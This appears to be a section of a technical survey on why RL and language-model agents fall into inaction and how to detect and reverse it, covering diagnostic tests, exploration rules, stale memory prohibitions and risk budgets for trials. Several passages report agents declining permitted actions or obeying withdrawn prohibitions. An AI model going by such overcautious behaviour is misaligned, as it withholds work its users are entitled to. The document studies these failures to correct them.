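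A model that keeps trying can appear to have given up. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test with Dutch word puzzles, the current models GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes returned no answer. In their reasoning, they had mostly cycled through the same candidate answers until they ran out of tokens. An evaluator who counted the blanks as abstentions would have been wrong, because the models had failed to stop in time.

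## Detecting and reversing learned inaction

An agent that returns nothing may have given up, may be unable to do the task, or may have run out of tokens while still trying. Four tests help tell these cases apart. Each test needs a fresh copy of the idle agent, because a forced success in one test leaves a record that could change the agent's behaviour in the next.

### Four tests

1. Force the agent to act in the situations where it chose to idle, and measure how often it succeeds. Success rules out inability. Failure does not settle the matter, because an agent that gave up early may never have practised. In that case, train another copy without the penalty, or with a bonus for exploring, and see how good it gets.
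2. Compare the value of acting with that of idling, using the measured success rate and the real rewards and costs. An agent that would win 1 point 40 percent of the time and lose 1 point otherwise loses 0.2 points per attempt on average. Its inaction is justified unless what it would learn is worth more than that.
3. Restore feedback on the abandoned action, by showing the agent what the action would have paid or by scheduling a few trials, and change nothing else. If the agent starts acting again, it was idle for lack of evidence. If it sees that acting pays and still does nothing, the cause may be an instruction, a habit of repeating its last choice, or training updates too small to have an effect.
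4. Clear the agent's context and memory and run it again. If it now acts, something in the record was holding it back, and putting back the failures, the notes and the idle rounds separately will show which. If it stays idle, the cause lies in its weights, its instructions or the task. Running the model from before its training shows whether the training is responsible.

Che and colleagues carried out the first two tests with unusual care. They made their silent model answer each of 500 questions 256 times. In the three runs, they could show for 461, 433 and 432 of the questions that the model was still right often enough for answering to earn more reward on average than declining. A high average accuracy over all 500 would have been weaker evidence, because the model could still have been right to decline many of them.

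In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) ran a test similar to the third. Language models inherited six one-line memories about a business. According to one, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and was not to be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this prohibition, but a model saw that record only if it used one of its two checks on the original memory. The six models did so in about one episode in five, and they followed the current record in only 34 of 150 decisions. When the experimenter redirected one of the two checks to the prohibition, that number rose to 145.

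In a repeat of the experiment, redirecting a check to the prohibition raised the share of such decisions by 81 percentage points, compared with 7 points when the check was redirected to an unrelated memory. So the models had lacked evidence, and they used it when they got it. However, they had not learned the prohibition from their own failures, and their alternatives to the discount were other business decisions rather than doing nothing.

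None of the four tests shows that bad luck started the inaction. Showing this requires an experiment that assigns early losses at random, like the betting test in the section on choosing over many rounds.

### Why single measures mislead

Average reward can rise while an agent gives up, because quitting avoids losses, and it can also be high by luck. When Austin and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a choice of five options, it tried only 1.1 of them on average, whether the options' names were helpful or misleading. Its regret score was 0.06 (close to perfect) with helpful names and 0.97 (close to the worst possible) with misleading ones. An evaluator who saw only the 0.06 would not have known that the model barely explored.

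A skilled agent that has no reason to vary its choices has low entropy, while an agent that wanders among safe cells, as Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents did, has high entropy.

A refusal rate means little unless we know whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. A model is right to decline 60 percent of a test if it would get those questions wrong, but even a 10 percent rate is too high if it knows all the answers. Refusal rates also miss inaction that involves no refusal, such as an agent walking in circles.

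Counting how often an agent abandons a good option is more direct. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured the "suffix failure" rate, the share of runs in which the model never chooses the best option after a given round. They also measured the share of choices that go to the least-used option, to detect the opposite failure, in which the model never settles on an option.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tracked how often agents chose their least-used option over 1,000 rounds, apparently on a scale where equal use of all options scores 100 percent. For the standard algorithm UCB, the score fell from 82 percent at round 100 to 15 percent at round 1,000, while the share of rounds spent on the best option rose from 33 to 65 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which received a summary of its results, had already fallen to 10 percent by round 100. It had narrowed its choices without settling on the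 best option, whose share of rounds rose only from 9 to 11 percent.

### Rules that bring an agent back

The section on dropped options described a learner that bets unless its running total is negative, and that learner makes a good test case here. It permanently gives up the good bet, which wins 60 percent of the time, in two-thirds of games. Several rules reduce that risk, but they leave the learner worse off if the bet is the bad one, which wins 40 percent of the time.

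A minimum exploration rate, or floor, requires

$$\pi(\text{bet})\ge\varepsilon,$$

whatever the learner's estimates. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a learner that has quit still bets about once every 20 rounds. It needs five such bets on average to bring its total from −1 back to zero, so it resumes after about 100 rounds. It may then quit again, and on average it quits twice before it stays with the bet for good. Altogether it sits out about 190 rounds and misses 38 in winnings, however long the game lasts. If the bet is bad, the floor makes it lose 0.2 every 20 rounds, on average, for as long as the game continues.

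An optimistic starting value, like the imaginary successes of Zhou and colleagues, makes the learner slower to quit, but once it quits, it never resumes. If its running total starts with a credit of 10, it quits only at a real net loss of 11, the best threshold for 1,000 rounds in the earlier calculation.

An upper confidence bound adds a bonus that grows while an option goes untried. In the form that Nie and colleagues use, the learner gives the bet a score of

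$$\text{average payoff}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the current round, $n$ is the number of bets so far and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. It bets when the score is above zero, the payoff of sitting out. Take $c=1$ and a learner that has lost all $n$ of its bets. Its average is −1, so it returns as soon as $\log t$ exceeds $n$. If it kept losing, it would bet in rounds 1, 3, 8, 21, 55 and 149. The waits get longer, but they always end.

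The table gives approximate average losses, compared with a learner that knows from the start whether to bet.

| Rule | Good bet, 1,000 rounds | Bad bet, 1,000 rounds | Good bet, 10,000 rounds | Bad bet, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 133 | 1 | 1,333 | 1 |
| Floor of 5% | 38 | 13 | 38 | 103 |
| Starting credit of 10 (15 for the longer game) | 2 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Upper confidence bound | 2 | 35 | 3 | 46 |

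The starting credit does best here, but choosing its size requires knowing roughly how long the game lasts. The confidence bound doesn't require that. Its loss on a bad bet grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, while the floor's loss grows in proportion to that number. The logarithm is essential, because a bonus of fixed width leaves a lasting chance of permanent failure, as Banihashem and colleagues proved. The table leaves out one advantage of the floor, which is that a learner that keeps testing at a steady rate can discover that a bad bet has turned good.

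Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, makes exploration depend on doubt. In each round the agent picks one version of the world at random, according to its current beliefs, and takes the best action for that version. If the good and bad bets were equally likely at the start, a learner with a net loss of $d$ bets with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^{\,d}}.$$

That is 12 percent at a net loss of 5 and 1.7 percent at a net loss of 10, so it returns less often as the evidence against the bet builds up.

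The mapping agent of Li and colleagues uses a version of this rule. For each goal on its map, it draws a number from a bell curve centred on the goal's average reward, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$ after $n$ attempts, and pursues the goal with the highest draw. It always tries untested goals first. One possible weakness is that a goal that fails twice with the same score has a measured variance of zero, so the agent will treat that score as certain unless the program sets a minimum variance.

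In tasks with many situations, designers often add a novelty bonus to the reward, such as $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s)}$ for reaching a situation $s$ that the agent has visited $n(s)$ times. Similar bonuses got the idle MysteryPath agents moving again. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalises repeats. In one example, an agent trained without the penalty had to cool a mug. It used 31 of its 50 steps on commands that did nothing, and never cooled the mug. An agent trained with the penalty finished in 8 steps. The penalty also reduced repeated observations on average over all episodes.

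However, an agent can seek novelty without gaining information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with two possible worlds and three situations. In both worlds, an agent that maximises the variety of situations it visits must choose an action that leads to one of two end points with equal probability. It therefore learns nothing about which world it is in, although it could have found out by following another policy.

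### Evidence without live losses

The remedy that loses the least is to show the agent what the declined option would have paid. If the learner in the table could record the result of every round it sat out, its total would recover in five rounds on average instead of 100. It would lose a total of about 2 if the bet were good and 3 if it were bad, however long the game. No rule in the table does as well in both cases. This works only if the result is visible and doesn't depend on the agent taking part, so it wouldn't help a robot that declines to jump, because there would be no jump to observe.

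A learner that starts badly can use other agents' results instead of its own. A learner that judges the good bet by one trial has a 40 percent chance of starting with a negative average. If it instead uses the first bets of ten other learners, the chance is 17 percent, and with a hundred it is under 2 percent. The other learners must have faced the same odds, and the results must include everyone who tried the bet, because results from only those who continued would make even a bad bet look good.

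Simulation is useful when an agent lacks skill at a task, because failures in a simulator do no damage. It is less useful for finding out whether acting is better than doing nothing, since the designer has to specify the simulated rewards. A trading agent can practise placing orders in a simulated market, but its profits there depend on the designer's assumptions about how prices move.

An option that was rightly abandoned may later improve. Suppose one retest costs $c$, the option has a chance $u$ per round of becoming worthwhile, and using it would then gain $g$ per round. Retesting every $k$ rounds costs $c/k$ per round. An improvement goes undiscovered for about $k/2$ rounds, which adds $ugk/2$ per round. The sum is smallest when

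$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{ug}}.$$

Suppose the agent loses 1 point each time it retries the booking service that returned an error, and gains 2 points per round when the service works. If the service has a 1 percent chance of recovering in each round, the agent should retry every 10 rounds. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, it should retry every 100 rounds. Because a hundredfold change in the chance changes the interval only tenfold, even a poor guess at the chance gives a reasonable schedule, which is much better than a note never to call the service again.

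### Aids for language-model agents

Telling a model to explore often has little effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, which worked only when combined with averages and written reasoning. A more specific instruction can have a larger effect. In a version of Nakayashiki's experiment, one sentence told the models to prefer checking memories that state a limit on a possible course of action. The number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A control sentence that told the models to prefer the oldest memories changed nothing. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory had no measurable benefit.

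The instruction succeeded in an easy test. Only three memories stated limits, the models could check two of them, and the outdated limit applied to the action the models were inclined to take. In a store with hundreds of prohibitions, models given the same instruction could use all their checks on prohibitions that are still valid.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that state-of-the-art models explored too little in three interactive tasks and often did significantly worse than simple rules. Periodic summaries of the history helped. So did splitting a fixed number of steps among several separate runs, although the paper's theory predicted no gain from splitting in these tasks. One possible reason is that separate runs do not inherit each other's early mistakes.

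Li and colleagues' agent keeps a list of what remains to be tried as well as a summary of what happened. It succeeded on 68.2 percent of the Reddit tasks in WebArena, well ahead of the agents with notes or full transcripts.

Stored lessons need particular care because they can remain after the conditions that produced them have changed. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a remedy for false notes like the one about the booking service, requiring every lesson to cite the episodes behind it. This would block unsupported lessons, but a lesson based on three failures during one ten-minute outage would still pass. A safer note includes the time and conditions of the failures and when to try again.

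According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), current systems rarely check whether a stored record is still valid before relying on it. In *STALE* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios, even models that recognised a memory was outdated did not necessarily act on the new information.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have an agent test each lesson before storing it. Each lesson must include when it applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and how to check that result. The agent tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 that could show that it is too general, and 16 that the agent already solves. In one run, the agent kept 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the first kind of task, mostly because they did harm elsewhere. Harmful lessons made up 3.6 percent of those it stored, compared with 10.6 percent without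 the tests for overgeneralisation.

Running forty test tasks per lesson is a lot of work, and many real tasks have no automatic check of success. The method also drops a stored lesson after enough later violations. That may not catch an outdated prohibition, because an agent that obeys it never tries the forbidden action and so gets no evidence that the prohibition is wrong. Prohibitions therefore need a scheduled retest, even if they passed every initial test.

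Training can make a model explore without such aids. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the choices UCB had made in earlier games. This raised its win rate, or how often it earned significantly more than the other models and methods, from 28 to 66 percent. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60 percent with summaries, and UCB itself reached 91 percent.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) compared this kind of imitation with reinforcement learning. Models trained either way learned rules that still worked in games six times as long as the training games, and reinforcement learning transferred more reliably to new kinds of game. But the trained models favoured short-term reward, which could make them do worse in the long run. So a model with a good average in the test games may still fail to retry an option after a bad start.

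*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) addresses this problem by training agents over several attempts at a task, so that an early failure can earn credit if it leads to a later success. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this method improved performance by 11 percent on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 percent on Minesweeper and 19 percent on Webshop, a simulated online store.

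When training has to penalise some actions, *RLVP* (2026) recommends also rewarding the permitted alternative and including demonstrations of it. Penalties alone could lead the model into an "inaction trap", and a reward for the alternative has no effect if the model never tries it. The demonstrations solve this by supplying the first successes, much as forced escapes did for the passive dogs.

### When a trial can do lasting harm

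Forced exploration can be too dangerous, because a fixed floor on how often an agent tries an action ignores the stakes. With a 5 percent floor, the agent makes about 50 trials in a thousand rounds. If each trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping a customer database, those trials carry about a 0.5 percent chance of losing it. Even harmless trials are wasteful once it is clear whether the action works.

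Designers can meet this objection by setting the amount of exploration according to what the agent could learn and what it could destroy. Roughly, a trial is worth making if

$$q\,g\,R>c+h\,L.$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the trial reveals a worthwhile action the agent would otherwise miss, $g$ is the gain per round from using that action, and $R$ is the number of rounds left. The ordinary loss from making the trial is $c$, the chance of lasting harm is $h$, and the size of that harm is $L$. With $q=0.2$, $g=2$ and $R=200$, the information is worth 80 points. If the trial loses 1 point and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing a million points of damage, its expected loss is 101 points, so the agent should not make it. On a disposable copy of the database, there is no lasting harm, so the expected loss falls to 1 point and the agent should make the trial.

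The formula is least reliable for the worst outcomes, because nobody can accurately estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The trial above would be a good one if the true chance of wiping the database were 1 in 100,000, but a terrible one at 1 in 1,000. A designer should therefore also limit the total risk for the whole task. If that limit is 1 in 1,000 and each trial carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the agent can make ten trials.

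Ten trials may not be enough to tell a good bet from a bad one. If an agent tries the bet in the worked example ten times and continues only if it wins at least five, it would keep the good bet 83 percent of the time but also keep the bad one 37 percent of the time. If this test is too unreliable and no safer source of evidence exists, the agent is justified in staying idle.
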